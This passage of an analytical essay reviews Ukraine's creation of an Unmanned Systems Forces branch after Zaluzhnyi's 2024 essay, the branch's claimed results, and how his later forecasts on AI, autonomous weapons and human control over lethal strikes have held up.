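On 6 February, five days after the essay appeared and two days before Zaluzhnyi's dismissal, Zelensky signed a decree on a separate branch of the armed forces for unmanned systems. Zaluzhnyi did not call for a separate branch in either version of the essay, although the decree looks like a direct response to it. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Forces of unmanned systems can be created in Ukraine*, the decree only told the government and the General Staff to "work out the issue" and make proposals.

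Much of the work had started earlier, some of it under Zaluzhnyi. Ukrinform's *World's first drone strike companies being formed in Ukraine* reports that he approved the creation of these companies in January 2023. Brovko's *Ukraine will create a new type of military* reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister in charge of digital policy, mentioned these companies when the decree came out. Zaluzhnyi wrote on Telegram that the General Staff had long been working on the ideas in his essay.

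Ukraine's drone output also grew more than a hundredfold between the start of the invasion and November 2023, according to ISW's *Ukraine’s Long-Term Path to Success*, and the number of manufacturers rose from 35 to more than 200. RBC-Ukraine quoted the minister for strategic industries as saying that in December 2023 the country was making over 50,000 first-person-view drones, which pilots steer through an onboard camera, a month. On 19 December, Zelensky promised a million drones in 2024 and said he also favoured specialised units, as the Kyiv Independent's *Zelensky: Ukraine to produce 1 million drones next year* reports. At the December rate, Ukraine would already make over 600,000 that year.

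The essay may have hastened the decree, but it did not start the policy. The government backed a draft decree on the new branch on 7 May, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Government backs decree on unmanned systems Armed Forces branch*. In June the defence minister appointed Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi to command it, and the branch was presented in Kyiv the next day, according to a report carried by Nordot. Sukharevskyi had used drones in the Donbas since 2016, before most of the army took them seriously, according to CSIS's *Why Ukraine is Establishing Unmanned Forces Across Its Defense Sector*.

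Ukraine marks 11 June as the branch's anniversary, while the Estonian research centre ICDS dates the presidential decree that established it to 25 June. Both dates fall within Zaluzhnyi's five-month timeframe. But by then Ukraine had only a branch with a commander, which covers part of one of his six subsystems, the use of forces. By July, when the five months ended, he was taking up his post as ambassador in London.

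Robert Brovdi, known by his call sign "Madyar", replaced Sukharevskyi in June 2025. According to ICDS, some of the strike companies grew into battalions and then regiments, and Brovdi's own regiment, Madyar's Birds, became a brigade and led the way in developing drone doctrine. So Zaluzhnyi's approval of the strike companies in 2023 probably shaped the branch more than anything he wrote in 2024.

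### What the drones have done since

The branch's most impressive figures come from its second year. Zelensky said on 11 June 2026 that it had struck more than 356,000 Russian targets in twelve months (President of Ukraine, *Unmanned Systems Forces Are a Fundamental Guarantor of Ukraine’s Security*, 2026). The branch claims to have killed or wounded 100,000 Russians in a year (Struck-Feshchenko, *Ukraine’s Drone Forces Claim 100,000 Russian Troops Eliminated in First Year*, 2026). RBC-Ukraine attributes a third of all Russian losses over the year to the branch. Radio Svoboda's *Сили безпілотних систем* reports that the branch has 2.5 per cent of the armed forces' personnel and accounts for 35 per cent of hits on enemy targets.

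Ukraine's drones as a whole have done far more, killing or wounding 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and late October 2026, according to ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026), a report from the military's own news agency. The monthly figures in h.ua's *Дрони ЗСУ задепонували або поранили 302 тисячі російських військових* (2026) range from 26,204 in February to 33,989 in March. According to the same article, the defence procurement agency ordered 300 per cent more drones in 2026 than in the year before.

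These claims come from one side in a war, although the defence ministry says that video of every hit is stored in Delta, the army's battlefield information system, and checked by a government technology agency. Brovdi says the real toll is higher because his pilots count only losses verified in Delta (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine's drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago*). The count could also be too high, since a video may not show how badly a man was hurt or whether another drone had already hit him.

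Units outside the branch still do much of Ukraine's drone fighting. In the first five days of October 2026, the branch's pilots counted 2,699 Russian infantry killed or wounded, or about 540 a day. Ukrainian drones overall averaged about 1,110 a day over the first 25 days of that month, so other units caused roughly half of those casualties. Zaluzhnyi had expected unmanned systems to change the structure of the whole armed forces, and the extent of drone use outside the branch brings the outcome closer to his essay than the creation of a single specialised branch would suggest.

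### Can drones make up for a shortage of soldiers?

Early responses to the essay were mostly sympathetic. Bailey and colleagues called it an "overarching strategy" for seizing the initiative despite Russia's advantage in people and equipment. The Conflict Intelligence Team, a group of investigators who follow the war, read it as a plan for returning to manoeuvre and noted that unmanned systems were probably the only tools Zaluzhnyi thought could do this (CIT, 2024). The essay's claim that drones could defeat a fleet without a navy's help already had good evidence to support it. The night before publication, Ukrainian sea drones sank the *Ivanovets*, a Russian missile corvette, near occupied Crimea.

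The case is harder to make on land. In *Ghost in the Machine*, a Texas National Security Review article, Ferguson (2025) argues that unmanned weapons do not remove the need for large numbers of soldiers. Ferguson, a US Army major, is writing about American and allied policy and does not mention Zaluzhnyi, but his reasoning applies to the essay. He argues that new weapons can seem to offer an easy victory until the enemy copies or counters them. Once the two sides are level, each needs huge reserves of people to hold its defences or to attack. He cites Iraq and Afghanistan, where planners hoped technology would make large occupation forces unnecessary, but the United States ended up with more than 100,000 troops in each.

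He also doubts that remote warfare saves as many lives as it seems to. An enemy who cannot reach a weapon's operator will look for easier targets, such as support crews, the engineers who design the drones and the workers who build them. This shifts some of the danger from soldiers in the trenches to civilians.

Ferguson's first point is awkward for Zaluzhnyi, who had explained the static front by saying that each side had learned to cancel out the other's weapons. He did not explain why drones would not be cancelled out too. He did foresee that Russia would look for defences and try to regain the initiative, and he called for better protection and countermeasures. In November 2025 Russia set up a drone branch of its own, which by one estimate had 114,000 people by May 2026.

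Zaluzhnyi asked for drones and mobilisation at the same time, and never claimed that Ukraine could do without soldiers. The short version says that technology can reduce reliance on heavy equipment, "though certainly not eliminate" it. Ferguson objects only to using unmanned weapons as a reason to let armies shrink. Zelensky wanted to address the shortage differently, through better rotation and a new approach to mobilisation. In his address on the day of the dismissal, he said that Ukraine had almost a million people in its defence forces, but that most of them had not experienced the front as the fighting minority had.

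The branch's record gives Zaluzhnyi some support, since a small part of the army now does a large share of the damage. But the same small force might not be able to hold the front, because infantry still have to occupy the ground that the drones watch. Casualty figures are weaker evidence for control of important terrain, the fourth of his decisive conditions, than for the others.

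## What has he said since about AI and autonomous weapons, and how well does it hold up?

Neither essay names artificial intelligence, but Zaluzhnyi has written a lot about it as ambassador. In the autumn of 2024, a few months after arriving in London, he wrote a foreword to *What Will Be Used to Fight World War III?*, a book by the journalist Roman Romaniuk. Ukrainska Pravda published an excerpt from the foreword in July 2025 under the title *A technological war of attrition and how to win it*. The excerpt already contains most of what he has forecast since.

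### A new meaning for parity

In November 2023 Zaluzhnyi had blamed the deadlock on parity between the two armies, but in the foreword he presents a return to parity as the way to end it. There, parity means a balance between the technology of attack and the technology of defence, which lets an attacker succeed by massing forces or using them more skilfully. He thinks this balance held from 1917 until the early 1970s, and that precision weapons did not upset it because attackers and defenders could use them equally well. By 2023, he writes, jamming had blocked most guided munitions and drones had made it impossible to move across the battlefield.

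He does not acknowledge the change, but the new version fits Russia's slow advance since 2023 better than the old one did.

He expected the balance to return within two years. Weapons would navigate without radio or satellite signals, using cameras, maps of the Earth's magnetic field or onboard neural networks. Interceptor drones and lasers would destroy or blind the enemy's reconnaissance drones. Cheaper strike drones, with longer range and more autonomy, would kill a strongpoint's defenders and cut off its supplies, and infantry could then occupy positions that were "in effect already abandoned".

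Even so, he thought large offensives unlikely. An attacker has to gather far more people and supplies than a defender, and neither country could replace its soldiers or pay for the stockpiles. He therefore expected a war of attrition, with each side increasingly using its drones against the other's economy.

Zaluzhnyi wrote that AI would make those strikes more accurate and cheaper, and that it might remove people "fully or partially" from decisions about which targets to engage. Autonomous swarms of cheap drones would attack infrastructure across a whole country, and the war might turn into "the remote dismantling of a nation's capacity to resist".

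In an interview that November, he predicted no serious breakthrough at the front until around 2027, the Kyiv Independent reported. According to Ukrinform's *Major breakthroughs on frontline unlikely before 2027*, he defined a breakthrough as an advance of 150 to 200 km, based on Soviet standards.

Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's decisive moment* later made the forecast sound more alarming. It says "totally ruthless" autonomous weapons will arrive by 2027, but gives no source for the phrase, which is not in the published excerpt. It also quotes Zaluzhnyi's sentence about removing people from targeting without the words "it is possible that", so the sentence reads as a prediction.

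### From jamming to machines that decide

Zaluzhnyi set out what he wanted from AI in a speech to a defence technology forum in London in April 2025. In the published text, *The evolving nature of warfare has redefined the fundamental principles*, he said that adopting AI quickly would bring an advantage in intelligence, planning, command and strikes, and added "autonomous combat systems (without human control)" to the list. He still called electronic warfare "perhaps the most important" area. He said Ukraine had to create a digital field, as he had proposed in the CNN essay, and protect it from Russian interference.

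He made his fullest argument for autonomy in a column for the Ukrainian weekly Dzerkalo Tyzhnya, which Interfax-Ukraine's *Innovation only way Ukraine can offset shortages* reported on 24 September 2025 and Kyiv Post reprinted in English. He wrote that strike drones caused almost 80 per cent of losses of people and equipment. Because the communications network was one of the weakest parts of the modern battlefield, he argued, unmanned systems would have to process information and make most decisions on board, with central control only in "exceptional or emergency cases". He added that such systems might also protect soldiers, because no person could match the speed and accuracy of a robot run by AI.

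He does not give a source for the 80 per cent or say whose losses he means, but the figure is plausible. In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, a Carnegie Endowment paper on the war's military lessons, Zagorodnyuk (2026) estimates that Ukraine's drone units make up 20 per cent of its personnel and inflict over 80 per cent of Russian casualties.

The column is also his most cautious statement about robots. He expected semi-autonomous strike systems first and fully autonomous ones later, but wrote that machines could not yet replace people at scale. Russia was flooding Ukrainian positions with small groups of infantry, and although most of these attacks failed, Ukraine still needed trained soldiers at the front to stop them.

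He also revised his account of the 2023 offensive. He now wrote that the main cause of the deadlock was a "classic insufficiency of forces", partly because the assault force had been split up and sent to other axes. Five months later, he told the AP much the same thing and blamed Zelensky. This account is hard to reconcile with the foreword, in which technology alone explains the deadlock.

### Robots in place of soldiers

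In February 2026, Zaluzhnyi told Chatham House, a foreign-affairs institute in London, that the front had become a "robotic kill zone". The kill zone is the belt on both sides of the front where drones can see and strike almost anything that moves. He had put its depth at 10 to 15 km in April 2025 and at more than 20 km that September. Harding's *Ukraine front line reduced to 'robotic kill zone'* reports that he put it at 30 km in the February speech. Euromaidan Press' *Frontline in Ukraine reduced to "robotic kill zone," Zaluzhnyi says* (2026) reports at least 25 km and adds that armies can no longer use the rear to a depth of 50 km.

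Syrskyi gave a depth of only 10 km in October 2025, according to the same Euromaidan Press article. The two generals may be measuring different things, since drones can hit some targets well beyond the belt where they hit nearly everything. Zaluzhnyi's figures at least show which direction he thinks the war is going.

He told the audience that robots were now carrying out assaults and taking prisoners, and that the traditional approach to mobilisation had "completely exhausted itself". He said future mobilisation would be technological and economic. This is a real change from the CNN essay, in which he wanted both drones and "unpopular measures" to find more soldiers. Chatham House's *Ukrainian ambassador Valerii Zaluzhnyi says future wars will require 'technological alliances'* (2026) reports him as saying that robotisation would keep armies effective without human involvement and reduce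 casualties. He was describing future wars, so he did not quite contradict the essay, but he had become much less interested in the infantry who hold the line in the meantime.

In August he criticised NATO, whose standards he had helped bring into the Ukrainian command system in 2019. The Ukrainian data-journalism site Texty.org.ua published extracts from a talk in Kyiv in which he said that Ukraine had used nearly every type of NATO weapon apart from nuclear arms, aircraft carriers, F-35s and Tomahawk missiles, and that Russia had found ways to counter all of them. He said a new weapon first leads to new ways of using it, then to new kinds of unit and eventually to a new doctrine. In his view, drones had taken Ukraine through that process while NATO kept a doctrine from the Second World War.

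His main example was HIMARS, which he said became useless within a month. That can't be right, because he described Ukraine as still relying on it in his own November 2023 essay. He now describes a gradual loss of effectiveness as a sudden and complete one.

A month later he was more interested in price, as Russia had begun to send large numbers of jet-powered Shaheds, faster versions of its Iranian-designed attack drone. NV's *Jet-powered Shahed drones signal shift to cheap machine warfare weapons* (2026) reports that he called the new model a missile that was "no longer a weapon reserved for the select few". According to Mukhina's *Future wars will be won* (2026), he concluded that cheap mass production would decide future wars as much as the best technology would. In his own text of the speech, published by OBOZ.UA, he warned that separate technical solutions would not defeat Russia without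 a strategy to wear down its capacity to fight.

In a Telegram post on 30 November 2026, quoted by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, he wrote that autumn 2023, when his first essay appeared, was the last time the war could have ended as a war between two countries. The quoted passages are about the world order and do not mention AI. The idea was not new, since he had already called the war global in an August interview reported by the Russian outlet Lenta.ru.

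### What AI was doing in the war by late 2026

If a pilot picks out a vehicle and software then steers the drone into it, the drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a person has still chosen the target. Most military AI in Ukraine is not autonomous for the same reason.

Danylo Tsvok runs the defence ministry's AI centre, which opened in March 2026. In a June Reuters report, *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*, Hunder (2026) reported that Ukraine was using AI to fly drones at targets, help plan operations and analyse data on Russian missile attacks. Pilots still flew most drones. Tsvok wanted a single operating system that would recommend decisions at every level, from a frontline unit to the high command, and he expected a "war of operating systems" with Russia in three to five years. Under his plan, people would still make the decisions.

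Finding targets is one of the more developed uses of AI. The defence ministry's Avengers system detects 70 per cent of enemy equipment in video and identifies a single target in 2.2 seconds, according to Odessa Journal. Those figures do not show how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank, and such mistakes matter more as people have less time to check for them.

Zelensky gave a much shorter timetable than Tsvok. In autumn 2026 he warned that both AI and people might be making battlefield decisions by the following year, and argued that Ukraine needed peace before then. RBC-Ukraine's *A year until war without people?* (2026) reported responses to the warning from people in the arms industry. The Ukrainian Council of Gunsmiths, an industry group, replied that AI was already routinely used to recognize targets, navigate without satellites and control swarms. In most combat systems, however,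 the software searched and calculated while a commander or operator decided whether to fire.

Dmytro Sofyna, who heads the AI company Winstars.AI, explained to RBC-Ukraine why that might change. After someone detects a target, people have to pass on the information and assess it before anyone acts. Software can do part of this work and make the response several times faster. It also makes the drone less dependent on its link. Both advantages shrink if the drone has to wait for permission, so there is constant pressure to remove the wait. Tsvok likewise told Reuters that AI could eventually outpace the people supervising it.

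Zagorodnyuk is more sceptical about the present. He writes that fully autonomous weapons are "still immature", that they often perform worse in battle than people expect, and that much of the intelligence in drone warfare still belongs to pilots and their teams. Tsvok and the manufacturers have reasons to stress progress, while Zagorodnyuk believes that drones are transforming war and has no obvious reason to play it down. His paper dates from April, though, and Ukrainian engineers often change their designs within weeks.

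Ground robots are further from replacing soldiers than Zaluzhnyi's February speech suggests. Ukraine was bringing in 25,000 of them in May 2026, according to RUSI's *Ukraine calls in 25,000 robots to be front-line 'cavalry'* (2026). 404 Media reports that Russian soldiers have surrendered to some, so he was right about robots taking prisoners. But a person may be operating a robot that takes a prisoner, and 404 Media doubts that such machines can make up for the shortage of infantry. Robert Tollast, a land warfare researcher at RUSI, thought a fight between robots was only "a matter of time", which implies that none had happened by May.

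### How the forecasts have turned out

The two years Zaluzhnyi allowed for attack to catch up with defence ended in the autumn of 2026 without it doing so. Kyiv Post reports that Russia lost more ground than it gained that spring. In August, according to PostPravda.info's *Technology Has Changed Warfare*, Zaluzhnyi argued that neither side could win on the battlefield. His later date of 2027 for a serious breakthrough has yet to be tested, but he no longer writes as though one were near.

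The technology he expected has partly arrived. Drones can now handle some navigation on board, and strike drones have become cheap and plentiful. But he underestimated how useful the same machines would be to defenders. A drone that resists jamming can stop an assault as well as support one, and attackers still have to leave cover. His third mechanism, in which drones cut off a position until infantry can take it, resembles the way Russia has fought since. In his column he describes drones choking off supplies while small groups slip through the gaps. These tactics have produced a slow advance, far short of 150 km in a week or two.

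He also assumed that the need to overcome jamming would push drones towards autonomy. In the summer of 2024, a few months before he wrote the foreword, Russia found a simpler method, which was to connect drones to their pilots with fibre-optic cable. Jamming cannot break that link, and a person still chooses the target. Jamming alone therefore does not make autonomy inevitable, though there is still a case for it because the cable limits where a drone can go.

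Zaluzhnyi was right about the need for interceptors but too hopeful about the timing. He had mainly wanted them to clear the front of reconnaissance drones, but by 2026 the more urgent problem was the jet-powered Shahed. NV reports that Russia launched five times as many in July as in June. Ukraine had field-tested four possible interceptors by the end of August and was testing five types in October (Taradiuk, 2026, *Ukraine aims to produce up to 400 interceptor drones*). Zelensky blamed a lack of money rather than engineering (Zoria, 2026, *Money, not engineering, is what stands between Ukraine and Russia's fastest drones*). This supports Zaluzhnyi's later point about cheap mass production better than his earlier forecast about inventions.

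His most accurate forecast was about infrastructure. Zagorodnyuk writes that Russia had recently been launching almost a thousand long-range drones in a single night, and Zaluzhnyi said in September that the attacks increasingly amounted to the deliberate destruction of transport, industry and social services across Ukraine. He attributed this above all to unmanned systems and AI. The evidence for the role of drones is much stronger than the evidence for the role of AI. A Ukrainian air-defence commander told Reuters that Russia was increasingly using AI to plan attacks on cities, but some of Russia's long-range drones had human pilots, who steered them over Starlink satellite internet until Ukraine restricted its use in February 2026. Russia could do enormous damage with large numbers of cheap drones, without the autonomous swarms Zaluzhnyi had predicted.

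### The argument over limits

Zaluzhnyi argues that autonomy is a military necessity because Ukraine cannot replace its trained soldiers quickly, jammers cut the links that remote control needs, and people react too slowly. He also believes that the first side to complete the transition will be able to impose its will on the other, so he wants Ukraine to complete it before Russia does. Zelensky sees the same race but wants the war to end before the machines are ready, although his government is building them too.

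Some military and industry figures doubt that drones have revolutionised war. They see Ukraine's drones as "poor man's airpower", a substitute for the air force it lacks. Zagorodnyuk reports that Armin Papperger, the head of the German arms manufacturer Rheinmetall, dismissed Ukraine's drone innovations in March 2026. Zagorodnyuk replies that Iran's cheap drones have since troubled American and Gulf forces despite their excellent aircraft, and that an air force that controls the sky at high altitude may still be unable to clear small drones near the ground. He concedes that Ukraine still needs artillery and armour, which makes his position more defensible than Zaluzhnyi's claim that traditional weapons "have become history". Neither man's evidence for a revolution depends much on full autonomy.

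People who want binding limits have a different objection, which would stand even if the weapons worked perfectly. Human rights advocates warn that machines could decide who lives and dies, that more civilians might be killed, and that holding anyone responsible would be harder. If a drone working alone attacks an ambulance, military necessity does not settle whether the commander, the manufacturer or nobody should answer for it. Supporters of autonomy can reply that a machine might keep soldiers out of the kill zone, and that an unenforceable ban would favour whichever army ignored it.

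Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade without agreeing on a treaty. In late September 2026, American and Russian diplomats got a provision on human control over AI in the use of lethal weapons removed from a UN draft, according to a Washington Post report cited by RBC-Ukraine. Campaigners consider human control the most important rule. The United States was also reviewing its own directive, whose original version required human control over autonomous and semi-autonomous systems.

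Ukraine has few formal rules of its own on military AI. An interview published by GZERO Media describes a white paper, which has no legal force, in which the government aims to avoid restricting military AI but promises to comply with international law. Officials broadly agree that a person must be able to stop a strike, which is a weaker safeguard than requiring a person to approve each one. Under the weaker rule, a drone attacks unless someone stops it, and nobody can stop it if jamming has cut the link.

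The system Zaluzhnyi outlined in his 2025 column, in which decisions are made on board and central control is kept for emergencies, would be hard to reconcile with a requirement that a person approve every strike. But he was describing where he thought the technology would go, and did not discuss what the law should allow. He does not say in any of these essays, speeches or interviews whether a person should have to authorise an attack, or whether he would support a treaty on autonomous weapons. When he said at Chatham House that "we will need technological alliances, not treaty articles", he was talking about how allied countries should pool their technology against Russia, not about arms control.
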